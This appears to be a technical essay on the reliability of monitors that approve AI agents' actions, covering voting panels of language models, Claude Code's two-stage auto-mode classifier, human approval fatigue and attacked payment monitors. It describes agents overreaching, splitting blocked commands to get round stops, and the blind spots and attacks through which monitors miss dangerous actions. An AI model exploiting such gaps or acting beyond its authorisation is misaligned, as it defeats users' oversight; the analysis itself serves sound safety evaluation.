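
This is below 2% only if $m$ is below 12.5%. If the two weaker monitors each miss 15%, the vote misses 2.8%, so the best monitor alone would be better.

The results above concern majority votes, but monitors can also use a 1ooN rule, under which a single vote is enough to stop an action. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4%. Nobody can tell which of the 15 to believe on an exam, but a 1ooN rule doesn't require this when an action is dangerous, because one correct vote stops it. Adding a weak monitor under this rule can't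 increase misses, but it adds that monitor's false stops.

The miss rate under 1ooN is the rate at which all the monitors miss the same action. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), a study of 67 models, found that estimates based on pairwise correlations were too low by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3 for the rate of joint failure on open-ended mathematics, coding and science questions. Designers should therefore count joint misses directly rather than estimate them from pairs.

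### Three models and nine substances

Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, applied the plant engineers' beta factor to a panel of language models. The models listed the hazard statements, which are coded warnings, for nine substances from saved web pages of the European Chemicals Agency. GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the small open-weight model Qwen2.5-VL-3B each read the pages ten times. A program then kept every code that at least two models had reported. A result counted as correct only if the whole list matched the agency's record.

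Nobody failed on the two substances with a single hazard statement. On the seven with more than one, the results were as follows.

| | Failures | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 | 69 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 | 70 |
| Majority vote | 1 | 70 |

The vote was far better than the two weaker models but no better than the best one.

To predict such a result from the models' separate failure rates, the researchers split each rate into a shared and an independent part. Let $\theta_a$ be the failure probability of model $a$, $\theta^{\min}$ that of the strongest model, and $\gamma$ the fraction of the strongest model's failures that come from a shared cause. Then

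$$\theta^c = \gamma\,\theta^{\min}, \qquad \theta_a^i = \frac{\theta_a - \theta^c}{1-\theta^c}$$

All three models fail together from a shared cause with probability $\theta^c$. Otherwise, each model fails independently with probability $\theta_a^i$, and the vote fails if at least two models do. The probability of a shared failure is a fraction of the strongest model's failure rate, because all three models can't fail together more often than the strongest one fails.

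This formula has the same weakness as the standard beta-factor model for plants, in which a shared cause always disables every device. GPT-5-mini hardly ever failed, so the term that $\gamma$ multiplies is almost zero, and raising $\gamma$ from 0 to 1 moves the upper estimate of the vote's failure probability only from 6.1% to 7.1%. The formula has no term for a cause that affects just the two weaker models, although those two can outvote the strongest.

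Gemini's and Qwen's failures didn't overlap, but that was largely luck. Gemini failed on only one substance, and Qwen failed on three others in all ten runs. If the substance Gemini failed on had been one of Qwen's three, the vote would have failed in about seven more runs, because Gemini returned no codes when it failed and Qwen always left one out. If the failures were placed at random among the seven substances, the chance of no overlap would be 4 in 7.

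Nine substances are too few to tell whether the vote or the best model fails less often. A model that misreads a page once will probably misread it again, so ten readings of one page are not ten independent tests. If GPT-5-mini's 90 correct runs were independent, they would show with 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than 3.3% of demands. If each substance counts as one test, its nine correct results show only that it fails on fewer than 28%. When Tunctürk and colleagues recalculated by substance, their estimates ranged from 0.4% to 34% for GPT-5-mini and from 0.4% to 32% for the vote. The range for the vote was 12% to 40% if one bad run in ten counts as failing the substance.

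### A voter that can fail

The vote's only failure came from how the program combined the answers. A server error had lost Gemini's answer, so the program required the two remaining models to agree on each code, and Qwen left one out.

A 2oo3 vote among monitors can likewise become 2oo2 if one monitor doesn't respond and the program still waits for two votes to stop. If each monitor independently misses 10% of dangerous actions, the chance of a miss then rises from 2.8% to 19%. If the program instead counts the missing verdict as a vote to stop, the other two monitors work as 1oo2 and miss only 1%, but cause more false stops. Claude Code is similarly cautious and blocks an action when it gets no readable verdict.

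Such faults are easy to overlook. Yang and colleagues ran an experiment in which models debated their verdicts, and found that their program had counted unreadable first-round verdicts as votes for the first answer. The program had not recorded how often this happened, so they could not tell how much of the apparent benefit came from the debate.

Tunctürk and colleagues give the voter its own failure probability, $\theta_V$. If $\Phi$ is the probability that the models' votes produce the wrong result, the whole panel fails with probability

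$$\theta_{\text{sys}} = \theta_V + (1-\theta_V)\,\Phi$$

The panel can't fail less often than its voter, however many models it has or how good they are. The assumed voter failure rate, $\theta_V$, was 0.1%, which made little difference. With a $\theta_V$ of 5%, even the lowest estimate of the panel's failure rate was 8.3%, about the same as the lowest estimate for Gemini alone.

They suggest sending disagreements to a human reviewer instead of the voter. But the reviewer can fail too, and never sees the cases in which all the models agree on a wrong answer.

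### When a panel helps

One can compare the conditions by applying the two formulas to 2oo3 panels of hypothetical monitors. The shared fraction of 56% comes from the correlation among the three leading models, and the other values are invented.

| Three monitors voting 2oo3 | Best monitor alone misses | Panel misses |
|---|---|---|
| Each misses 10%, independent errors, perfect voter | 10% | 2.8% |
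| Same, but 56% of misses shared | 10% | 6.2% |
| Same as first row, but the voter fails 5% of the time | 10% | 7.7% |
| 56% of misses shared and the voter fails 5% of the time | 10% | 10.9% |
| Misses of 2%, 15% and 15%, independent errors, perfect voter | 2% | 2.8% |

A majority vote helps when its members are about equally good, make different errors and have a reliable program to combine their verdicts. In this example, the panel still beats a single monitor if its members share errors or the program is unreliable, but the two problems together cancel the whole benefit. A 5% failure rate would be high for a program that only counts votes, but it is more plausible if verdicts sometimes arrive late or unreadable and the program treats them as approvals.

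A panel is best compared with the best single monitor, because a designer who decides against a panel still has to choose one monitor. To pick a second monitor, the designer can collect dangerous actions that the best one misses and run the candidates on them. The share that a candidate also misses is $c$, which matters more than the candidate's overall accuracy or who developed it. The candidate's verdicts on harmless actions then show how many false stops it would add.

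## Claude Code's two-stage check: fewer false stops, more misses

In auto mode, a monitor approves Claude Code's actions in the user's place. Claude Code calls the same model up to twice per action. The fast stage answers only yes or no and flags anything doubtful. The reasoning stage runs only on flagged actions, considers them more carefully, and can still let them through. It can therefore overturn false stops but can't catch dangers the fast stage missed. Anthropic published the design and its error rates in March 2026. Adding the reasoning stage cut false stops from 8.5% to 0.4% of harmless actions but raised misses from 6.6% to 17% of dangerous ones.

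### What reaches the classifier

Most file reads and most edits inside the project skip both stages. Anthropic exempted the edits because this keeps routine coding fast and the user can review them afterwards through version control. The classifier checks shell commands, web requests, external tool calls and changes outside the project.

Users can also write rules that allow certain commands in advance. A rule for running a project's tests is narrow, but a rule for every Python command allows practically anything, since a Python script can delete files or send data. By June 2026, about 48% of active command-line users had a rule that broad, according to Anthropic. Auto mode keeps the narrow rules but suspends the broad ones, which would let the commands that could do the most damage skip the check.

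The classifier gets only the user's messages and the agent's commands, so that neither the agent's arguments nor text planted in a file or web page can influence it. On Anthropic's test set of overreaching actions, adding the agent's messages and the tool results made the classifier less accurate. With the commands alone, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had clearly asked for.

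The classifier doesn't see tool results, so if the agent cancels job abc123 and the user never named that job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job ID or invented it. Anthropic accepts this limitation because leaving out tool results protects the classifier against planted instructions.

The classifier is instructed to judge what a command would actually do, however harmless it looks. It has more than twenty rules for blocking actions such as irreversible deletion, data leaks and changes to shared systems. Anything the agent chose by itself counts as unauthorised until the user approves it.

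### Why the cascade is a 2oo2 vote

The fast stage can output only a single token, the smallest unit of text a model produces, and its last instruction is to "err on the side of blocking". If it doesn't flag the action, the action runs. If it does, the reasoning stage gets the same prompt, except that the last instruction is to reason carefully before giving a verdict. The server can reuse most of its work on the shared text, so the second call takes less computation than a fresh one.

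An action therefore stops only if both stages vote to stop it, which is a two-out-of-two (2oo2) rule. Running the reasoning stage on every action and requiring both votes would give the same verdicts but use more compute.

A person can also serve as the second stage. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who had begun to build such a system before auto mode existed. A small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent anything sensitive to a person. Any dangerous action the model approved would have gone through, however careful the person was.

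Anthropic tested the fast stage alone and both stages together on three sets of actions.

| | Actions | Fast stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| False stops, real calls by Anthropic staff | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses, real overreaching actions | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses, synthetic data leaks | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

These figures also show how the reasoning stage treats the actions it receives. Let $m_1$ and $f_1$ be the error rates of the fast stage, $r$ the share of rightly flagged actions that the reasoning stage releases, and $k$ the share of wrongly flagged ones that it still stops. Then

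$$m = m_1 + (1-m_1)\,r, \qquad f = k f_1$$

Solving for $k$ gives 4.7%, so the reasoning stage clears about 95% of false flags. Solving for $r$ shows that it also wrongly clears 11% of the flagged real overreaching actions and 4% of the flagged leaks. The reasoning stage is clearly good at telling false flags from correct ones, but misses still rise considerably because the fast stage had so few.

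### The price of one extra miss

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 checked actions is dangerous and that the real overreaching actions are typical of the dangerous ones. Then out of 10,000 actions, 10 are dangerous and 9,990 are harmless.

| Per 10,000 checked actions | Fast stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False stops | 849 | 40 |
| Misses | 0.66 | 1.7 |
| Share of stops that are right | 1.1% | 17% |

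The reasoning stage avoids about 810 false stops in exchange for about one extra miss. The extra misses come to 1.04, so the exact rate is closer to 780 to one. With $b$ for the base rate,

$$\frac{(1-b)(f_1-f)}{b\,(m-m_1)} = \frac{0.999 \times 0.081}{0.001 \times 0.104} \approx 780$$

The number of false stops avoided per extra miss depends heavily on $b$, the share of checked actions that are dangerous, which nobody has measured well for agents. If $b$ is 1 in 100, the reasoning stage avoids only about 77 false stops per extra miss. With $b$ back at 1 in 1,000 and the figures for leaks in place of those for overreaching actions, it avoids about 2,100.

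If a false stop caused only a retry, the reasoning stage would look like a mistake wherever a miss does more harm than 780 retries, as losing a production database surely does. But false stops also count toward a session's limit of twenty stops. The fast stage alone would stop 8.5% of harmless actions, so a session would reach that limit after about 235 checked actions, compared with about 5,000 with both stages. Users would get back the interruptions that auto mode is supposed to spare them, and some would turn it off.

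The formula for plant operators who bypass a shutdown system applies here too. If users had the fast stage alone and switched it off for a fraction $p$ of the dangerous actions, the miss rate would be $p + (1-p) \times 0.066$. This reaches 17% when $p$ is 11%, at which point the fast stage alone would be no safer than the two-stage check. It seems quite possible that the extra false stops would lead users to switch it off that often, given how many had already written rules that allow nearly everything.

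### How much 52 cases can establish

A miss rate of 17% on 52 actions means nine misses, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. For the fast stage, 6.6% of 52 is 3.4 actions, so that figure is presumably an average over several runs. The reasoning stage therefore added only five or six misses on real actions. With so few cases, the true increase could be from about 5 to 22 percentage points, which corresponds to a range of about 1,700 down to 370 false stops avoided for each additional miss.

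The cases come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or a later review flagged it, so they leave out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which may well be harder for a classifier to catch too. Anthropic also tuned the fast stage on its set of real overreaching actions, so the 6.6% is probably somewhat optimistic for new cases.

The false-stop rate has a much narrower interval, 0.3% to 0.5%, but Anthropic doesn't specify whether the 10,000 calls include the reads and edits that skip the classifier. If they do, the rate among checked actions is higher than 0.4%. The calls also come from Anthropic's staff, whose projects and habits may differ from those of other users.

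### What the two stages have in common

When Anthropic published the figures, both stages used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with the same input and nearly the same instructions. Asking the same model again barely improved the panels of language models, but here the second call removed 95% of the false flags. The fast stage has to flag anything doubtful and has no room to reason, which probably explains why a second call with less cautious instructions and room to reason changes many of its verdicts.

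Under 2oo2, an action that either stage misses goes through, so it does no extra harm if both stages miss it. The miss rate is $m_1 + m_2$ minus the share that both stages miss, where $m_2$ is what the reasoning stage would miss if it checked every action. Anthropic doesn't give $m_2$, but it must lie between 10.4% (if the reasoning stage would catch everything the fast stage misses) and 17% (if it would catch none of it). The more the misses overlap, the closer the cascade comes to the reasoning stage working alone, with the fast stage only saving time and money.

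Missing information is a bigger problem. Suppose that a dangerous and a harmless action look identical to a monitor. It stops both with the same probability $s$, so $m = 1-s$ and $f = s$, and therefore

$$m + f = 1$$

More caution or longer reasoning changes $s$ but not the sum. Nor does a vote among several monitors that all have the same input.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Shall We Approve?* with 102 dangerous coding tasks. Each had a harmless version with the same request and command, differing only in the code that the command ran. TS-Guard, a monitor that reads the text of the proposed action, stopped 8.8% of the dangerous commands and 8.8% of the harmless ones, as the formula predicts.

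Wu and colleagues also ran Claude Code's auto mode with GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier instead of a Claude model, and harm occurred in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks. They then replaced the classifier with a monitor that used the same GPT model but also received a report of what the command had done in an isolated trial run. Harm fell to 6.9%, and the monitor blocked only 2.0% of the harmless twins, compared with 3.9% for auto mode. Since the model was the same, the improvement came from the trial-run report. However, a trial run shows only what a command does once, in isolation, and the researchers did not test the monitor against an attacker who adapts to it.

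Anthropic's instructions cover part of this gap. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier is supposed to judge the script's contents, which appear in the agent's earlier commands. This doesn't help with code that was in the project before the session began.

Claude Code also has a separate probe that scans tool results for planted instructions and, if it finds any, adds a warning for the agent. The classifier never receives those tool results, so the probe's errors should overlap less with the classifier's. But the probe can't approve or block actions, and it looks for attempts to manipulate the agent, not for the agent's own mistakes.

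### When the classifier recognises the danger but misreads consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the dangerous part of the action, such as a deletion or a force-push (which overwrites the history of a shared branch), but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user might have asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) without mentioning force-pushing. Or the user might have approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treated that approval as covering the new action too.

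This may help explain why reasoning adds misses. About three fifths of the misses on real actions happened in the reasoning stage, after the fast stage had flagged the action. A model that searches a long conversation for permission has a fair chance of finding something that resembles it. Anthropic doesn't break down the causes by stage, so this explanation is a guess. Anthropic tried rewording the prompt, but the drawbacks of every fix it found outweighed the benefits.

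Another model reading the same messages might easily draw the same wrong conclusion about consent, because the messages themselves are ambiguous. The user can resolve the ambiguity by answering one question.

Delegation raises the same problem. When the main agent hands part of a job to a subagent, a second agent that works under it, the main agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so everything the subagent does may look authorised. Claude Code therefore checks the task before handing it over, while it is still recognisable as the main agent's own choice.

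The current rules, as Anthropic documents them, are strict about consent. A user who asks Claude Code to "clean up the repo" has not authorised a force-push, but one who says "force-push this branch" has. An approval covers one action unless the user makes it a standing approval. Some rules, including the one against leaking data, apply even if the user asks for an exception. But in the March version, the classifier was also instructed to read consent conservatively and still got it wrong, so stricter wording may not be enough.

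### Making a false stop cheap

After a stop, the agent gets the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way and not to work around the block. Anthropic estimates that a false stop leads to a single retry, after which the agent usually finds another path. If every false stop ended the session instead, even a 0.4% rate would be a serious nuisance on long jobs. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default.

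At the software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May 2026 included at least one stop. Vorwerck takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful, but false stops alone could produce that figure. With a false-stop rate of 0.4%, a session of 26 checked actions has a 10% chance of at least one false stop even if the agent does nothing dangerous.

Retries also give a dangerous action more than one chance. If the classifier misses 17% of dangerous attempts and the agent keeps making new ones, the chance that one gets through before three stops in a row is

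$$1 - 0.83^3 \approx 43\%$$

Over twenty attempts it would be 98%. This assumes that each attempt is as easy to catch as the last and that the agent keeps trying, though it would usually give up or find a harmless alternative. Still, the calculation shows why Claude Code hands control to the user after three stops in a row or twenty in a session. The limits also help when retrying doesn't fix a false stop. Anthropic says repeated blocks usually mean that the classifier lacks information about the user's systems, in which case each new attempt is likely to be blocked for the same reason.

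In most sessions, the agent now gets only the name of the rule it broke, without a written explanation, which may make a safe alternative harder to find. Claude Code also used to end an unattended run when it reached either limit. It now blocks the action and lets the agent continue, so a few false stops no longer make a run fail, but nothing halts an agent that keeps trying.

### A stress test on ambiguous requests

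In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode in spring 2026 on requests with a clear purpose but an unclear scope. They wrote 128 prompts for four kinds of maintenance work: deleting old branches, cancelling jobs on a computing cluster, restarting services and removing stored files. A prompt might ask the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a cluster where other people had jobs with similar names. The prompts varied in how explicit they were, how many targets they could cover, and whether the targets were in a low-risk or high-risk environment. For each prompt, the ticket number, owner and environment determined exactly which targets the user had authorised.

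The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that would change something. Claude Opus judged whether each one stayed within the authorised targets, and a person who checked 50 of these judgements agreed with 44. By Opus's judgements, 142 actions were dangerous.

| | Dangerous actions | Missed | Harmless actions | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All actions | 142 | 115 (81.0%) | 111 | 22 (19.8%) |
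| Checked by the classifier | 91 | 64 (70.3%) | 69 | 22 (31.9%) |
| Project file edits, which skip it | 51 | 51 (100%) | 42 | 0 (0%) |

The exempt edits raise the overall miss rate and lower the overall false-stop rate, since Claude Code allows all of them. But the classifier did badly even on the actions it checked. It stopped 27 of 91 dangerous actions (30%) and 22 of 69 harmless ones (32%), so its verdicts gave almost no information about which actions were dangerous.

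Part of the reason is probably that the classifier doesn't see tool results, such as the cluster records that show whether a job belongs to the user. Ji and colleagues suspect that it relies on how sweeping a command looks, because it often let precise but unauthorised deletions through and was more likely to stop commands with many targets. The miss rate fell from 94% for requests that named a single target to 78% for the broadest requests, though part of that drop came from differences in the kind of work.

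In the high-risk environment, the classifier's misses fell from 88% to 75% of dangerous actions, but its false stops rose from 9% to 35% of harmless ones. It also missed 17 of 22 dangerous branch deletions, although vague requests to delete branches are one of the cases Anthropic built the check to stop. The agent completed 42 of the 128 tasks safely with the monitor and 38 without it, a difference that could easily be chance because each prompt ran only once.

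Some of the false stops are repeats, because the agent split a blocked command into several smaller ones and the classifier stopped those too. The systems were simulated, and the researchers caution against applying their figures to ordinary use.

### Why 17% and 70% can both be right

Like a program's PFD, a monitor's $m$ and $f$ hold only for a particular mix of actions. The stress test deliberately placed authorised and unauthorised targets side by side, whereas Anthropic's 52 actions came from ordinary work in which an agent had gone too far. Both $m$ and $f$ would stay the same if only the base rate changed, but they change when dangerous actions become harder to recognise or harmless ones look more suspicious.

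If a quarter of dangerous actions in real use resembled those in the stress test and the rest resembled Anthropic's, the classifier would miss about 30% of them. The false-stop rate is even more sensitive to the mix of actions because it starts so low. If only 1% of harmless actions were as confusing as those in the stress test, the rate would rise from 0.4% to 0.7%. A team that mostly edits its own code could therefore see error rates close to Anthropic's, while a team that manages shared servers through vague requests could see much higher ones.

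### What Anthropic has changed since

Several later changes give the classifier more information. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code now checks whether any exists and passes the result to the classifier. The classifier also gets the project's standing instructions, and Anthropic has added a check of whether code is being uploaded to a public, private or trusted destination. This information comes from the project and its servers, not from the agent's account, so it addresses the weakness the two stages share. In an outside retest, the revised classifier missed fewer planted attacks. Users can now also send every shell command to the classifier, including those a narrow rule would have allowed.

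The classifier now uses Claude Sonnet 5 by default, so the March error rates and the stress test results come from an earlier version. Ordinary edits to project files still skip the check, except for writes to certain protected locations.

The biggest change is in who uses auto mode. In March, Anthropic aimed it at people who would otherwise skip all checks, and conceded that it was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully approves each action. It has since become the default on every plan, partly because the classifier stopped far more dangerous commands than paid testers did in a company study. Anthropic still recommends that users themselves review the agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to production systems.

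## A human and a classifier judging the same 1,053 commands

In the Anthropic study that helped make auto mode the default, people stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier stopped 89% of the same commands. The published counts also show how often both missed the same command, which matters if a person is to be the second monitor.

### One swapped prompt per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. An Anthropic chart caption describes them as developers. They worked in a test environment, not on their own code, and answered permission prompts while they worked. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not on which behaviour.

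Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so the dangerous command never ran. The classifier judged the same commands.

### The four possible outcomes

Of the 1,053 commands, the testers stopped 143 and the classifier stopped 937. Both stopped 137 of the commands, only the classifier stopped 800, only the testers stopped 6, and neither stopped the remaining 110.

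| | Classifier stopped | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either vote had been enough to stop a command (1oo2), the pair would have caught 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6%, only 0.6 percentage points more than the classifier alone. If both votes had been required (2oo2), the pair would have caught 137, or 13.0%, slightly fewer than the testers alone.

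The testers missed 110 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so $c$ was 95%. In a pair of plant transmitters, that would look like a severe common-cause failure. But the testers missed 86% of all the commands, so they would have missed most of these 116 even if their errors had nothing to do with the classifier's. Under independence, the expected number of joint misses is

$$1{,}053 \times \frac{910}{1{,}053} \times \frac{116}{1{,}053} \approx 100$$

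The actual number is ten higher. If every command counts as a separate test, a gap that large would arise by chance in only about one in 200 experiments, so some commands were probably harder for both. The evidence is weaker if many testers saw the same few commands, and Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used.

Shared errors still explain little of the disappointing 1oo2 result. A second monitor as good as the classifier, with independent errors, would have caught about 103 of the classifier's 116 misses. An independent monitor as weak as the testers would have caught about 16, and the testers actually caught 6. Of the shortfall of about 97 catches, about 87 are therefore due to the testers' weakness and about 10 to shared errors. Even without shared errors, the pair's catch rate would have been only 90.5%.

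The correlation between the two sets of errors is a poor guide here because, with miss rates as far apart as 86% and 11%, it couldn't have exceeded 0.14. The measured value of 0.09 therefore can't be fairly compared with the 0.56 for three leading language models. It is more informative to compare $c$ with the second monitor's overall miss rate (here 95% with 86%) and to count the catches the second monitor adds.

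### Approving out of habit

The testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. People who answer many such prompts tend to start approving them without checking, which is known as *approval fatigue*. Similarly, a plant transmitter's chance of a hidden fault grows with the time since its last test.

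The decline hardly affects a 1oo2 pair, because the classifier makes nearly all of the pair's catches, but it severely weakens a 2oo2 pair, which can never catch more than the person does.

Some of the decline may reflect which testers reached the later prompts. Testers who approve without reading get through more prompts, so the late group may have contained more careless people unless the position of the dangerous command was random. Experiments that control the amount of repetition avoid this problem. In *Your Attention Please* (2013), Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues had people repeatedly dismiss the same dialog box by clicking "yes". Then a line of text in the box, until then irrelevant, changed to an instruction to click "no". With a plain dialog, only 14% did so the first time. A year later, in *Harder to Ignore?*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues compared low and high levels of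 repetition. The share of people who responded to the change was three times smaller with high repetition, which is about the same as the fall from 17% to 5%.

People can become less careful about warnings even when they see only a few a day. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues followed 102 students for three working weeks in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018). Each day the students installed and ranked three apps from an app store that the researchers had secretly built. They were told to refuse any app that asked for one of four permissions, such as deleting their photos, and had to pass a quiz on the list before they started. At first they refused 87% of the risky apps. Among students whose warnings always looked the same, that fell to 55% by the end, although they saw fewer than five warnings a day. Among students whose warnings kept changing in appearance, it fell only to 76%.

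More than a third of those warnings were risky, so the students can't have stopped checking just because danger was rare.

Evidence from medicine suggests that the number of prompts matters more than how long they have been in use. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed records from 112 primary care clinicians. For each additional reminder per patient visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder, and they also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats. Yet acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over the following months. A long coding session brings both more prompts and more repetition, so Anthropic's figures can't separate the two effects.

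### Rare dangers

Rarity also makes people miss more. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's routine screening over nine months, slowly enough that only about 1% of all cases had cancer. The 14 radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a single session, where half had cancer, and missed 12%. They also knew that the second reading was an experiment, but they probably didn't try harder on it than on what they took to be real patients.

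False alarms moved the other way, from 20% in routine screening to 27% in the experiment, though that difference could be chance. The pattern fits a change in how much evidence a person wants before raising an alarm. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large shift of this kind when targets were rare, but no reliable change in people's ability to tell targets from other items. The literature showed signs of publication bias, so the true shift is probably smaller. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attributed more of the misses to lapses of attention.

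A change in the base rate alone doesn't affect $m$ or $f$ for a classifier that judges each action separately, but it probably raises one and lowers the other for a person. Anthropic's testers met one dangerous command in a session of perhaps dozens of prompts. If the real share is closer to one in a thousand, users may be even less alert than the testers. At the other extreme, scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* describes a game in which players approve or reject an agent's commands. The players missed far fewer threats than the testers, presumably because they were looking for threats, although some of the game's prompts lacked the context needed to judge the commands.

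### False stops, and people's own projects

Every command in the count was dangerous, so the experiment gives no false-stop rate for the testers. Data from real use gives a rough upper limit. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, so they can't be stopping much more than 3% of harmless actions. Some of those refusals will be changes of mind rather than mistakes about danger. The approval rate alone is weak evidence of carelessness, because if one action in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts.

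Suppose a person reviewed every action alongside the classifier, one action in a thousand was dangerous, and for every 1,053 dangerous actions the person caught 6 that the classifier missed, as the testers did. The person would have to answer about 175,000 prompts to make one such catch, and might refuse up to 5,000 harmless actions in the process.

People may be more careful with their own code than with a vendor's test environment. Users reject 39% of the plans an agent presents, but the evidence on single commands is not encouraging. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about their own work, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% said the same. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with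 agents did this more often than those who didn't. These self-reports don't measure how many dangerous actions got through.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model judged that 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These sessions are closer to ordinary work than the experiment, but users chose their own mode, and the comparison covers only flagged sessions.

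Sometimes an approval prompt doesn't give even a careful reader enough information to spot the danger. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) traces 105 of 290 reports of file damage partly to problems with user review. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (a few had both problems). For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

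The 6 commands that only the testers caught may also understate what users could add on ambiguous requests, provided that they read the prompt. Most of the classifier's misses that Anthropic examined earlier were mistakes about whether the user had consented, and users know best what they agreed to. The testers had little chance to use such knowledge, because they were working in an artificial project and the command was dangerous whatever they had asked for.

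### A reviewer who sees only flagged actions

In the experiment, the testers and the classifier judged every dangerous command separately. In auto mode, a person usually gets involved only after the classifier has stopped an action and the agent asks for approval. If the person's approval lets the action run, this is another 2oo2 cascade, because the person can release actions the classifier stopped but can't stop any that it allowed.

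The selection also changes how often the reviewer meets danger. Take 100,000 actions, of which 100 are dangerous, and a classifier that stops 89% of the dangerous ones and 0.4% of the harmless ones. (The second figure comes from Anthropic's March tests of an earlier version, so this is only an illustration.)

| The person reviews | Prompts | Share that are dangerous | What the person can change |
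|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | Depends on the voting rule |
| Only what the classifier stopped | 489 | About 1 in 5 | Can release actions (2oo2) |
| Only what the classifier allowed | 99,511 | About 1 in 9,000 | Can add stops (1oo2) |

A person who checks the actions the classifier allows has to find 11 dangerous ones among nearly 100,000, under conditions that make people inattentive. Reviewing the actions it stops instead involves about 200 times fewer prompts, and dangerous actions are common among them, but each mistaken approval lets through a dangerous action the classifier had stopped.

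If people reviewed flagged commands the way the testers reviewed theirs, the cascade would stop only 13% of dangerous actions, compared with 89% for the classifier alone. They would probably do much better, because they would see fewer prompts and a larger share would be dangerous, but we can't tell from the experiment how much better. Even a person who stopped 88% of the flagged dangerous actions, matching the radiologists at their best, would lower the total to 78%. The designer has to weigh that loss against the 400 false stops that the person could release.

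After three stops in a row, Claude Code returns to manual approvals. The person then becomes the only monitor for the actions that need approval, in a session that has just produced several suspicious ones.

How the prompt looks affects what reviewers do with it. *The Fog of Warnings* reports that habituation to frequent, harmless notifications carries over to a one-time security warning because the two are similar, so a flagged action should not appear in the same dialog box as a routine request. In the 2013 experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, dialogs that imposed a delay or required an action before people could click "yes" raised the share who noticed that the text had changed from 14% to between 44% and 74%. Retyping the critical text worked best. In their follow-up, repetition did not weaken the two designs that made people interact with the changed text. Few users would put up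 with that for 100,000 prompts, but they might for the 489 that the classifier has stopped.

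## Approving payments: monitors that read different records

Both stages of Claude Code's check read the same messages, so neither can detect what those messages leave out. Zanolini instead tested payment monitors that each compare the proposed action with different records.

### One payment, twelve monitors

In the test, a user asks an agent to pay a supplier, and the agent proposes a payment with a payee, account, amount and reference. The user doesn't give the account or the amount, so a monitor has to look them up in the invoice e-mail, the vendor record in the company's accounting system, or the vendor's web portal. Any one of the three is enough to tell whether the payment is correct. Zanolini calls each such independent record a *source*.

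Four small open-weight models (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Ministral, with roughly 4 to 9 billion parameters) each run as three monitors, one per source, for a total of twelve. Every monitor sees the user's request, the proposed payment, its one source and the *justification*, a free-text note from the agent. An attacker can therefore reach four monitors through one source, or all twelve through the justification.

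Some attacks were designed to get a fraudulent payment approved (a miss), and others to get a correct payment blocked (a false stop). Zanolini ran a pilot and then a larger study with new payments and new attacks, and set the hypotheses and pass marks for each in advance. The larger study had 6,560 cases, all but 80 of which contained an attack.

### Two lists of joint failures

For each attack in the pilot, Zanolini recorded which monitors gave the wrong verdict on at least half of the payments and treated them as a set that can fail together. Zanolini then listed these sets, as researchers in distributed computing do for servers that may fail together. Under the classical theory, if any two sets in the list together include every monitor, no rule for combining the verdicts can avoid both kinds of error. Two of the pilot's sets did together include every monitor, and Zanolini dropped the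 larger study that had been planned.

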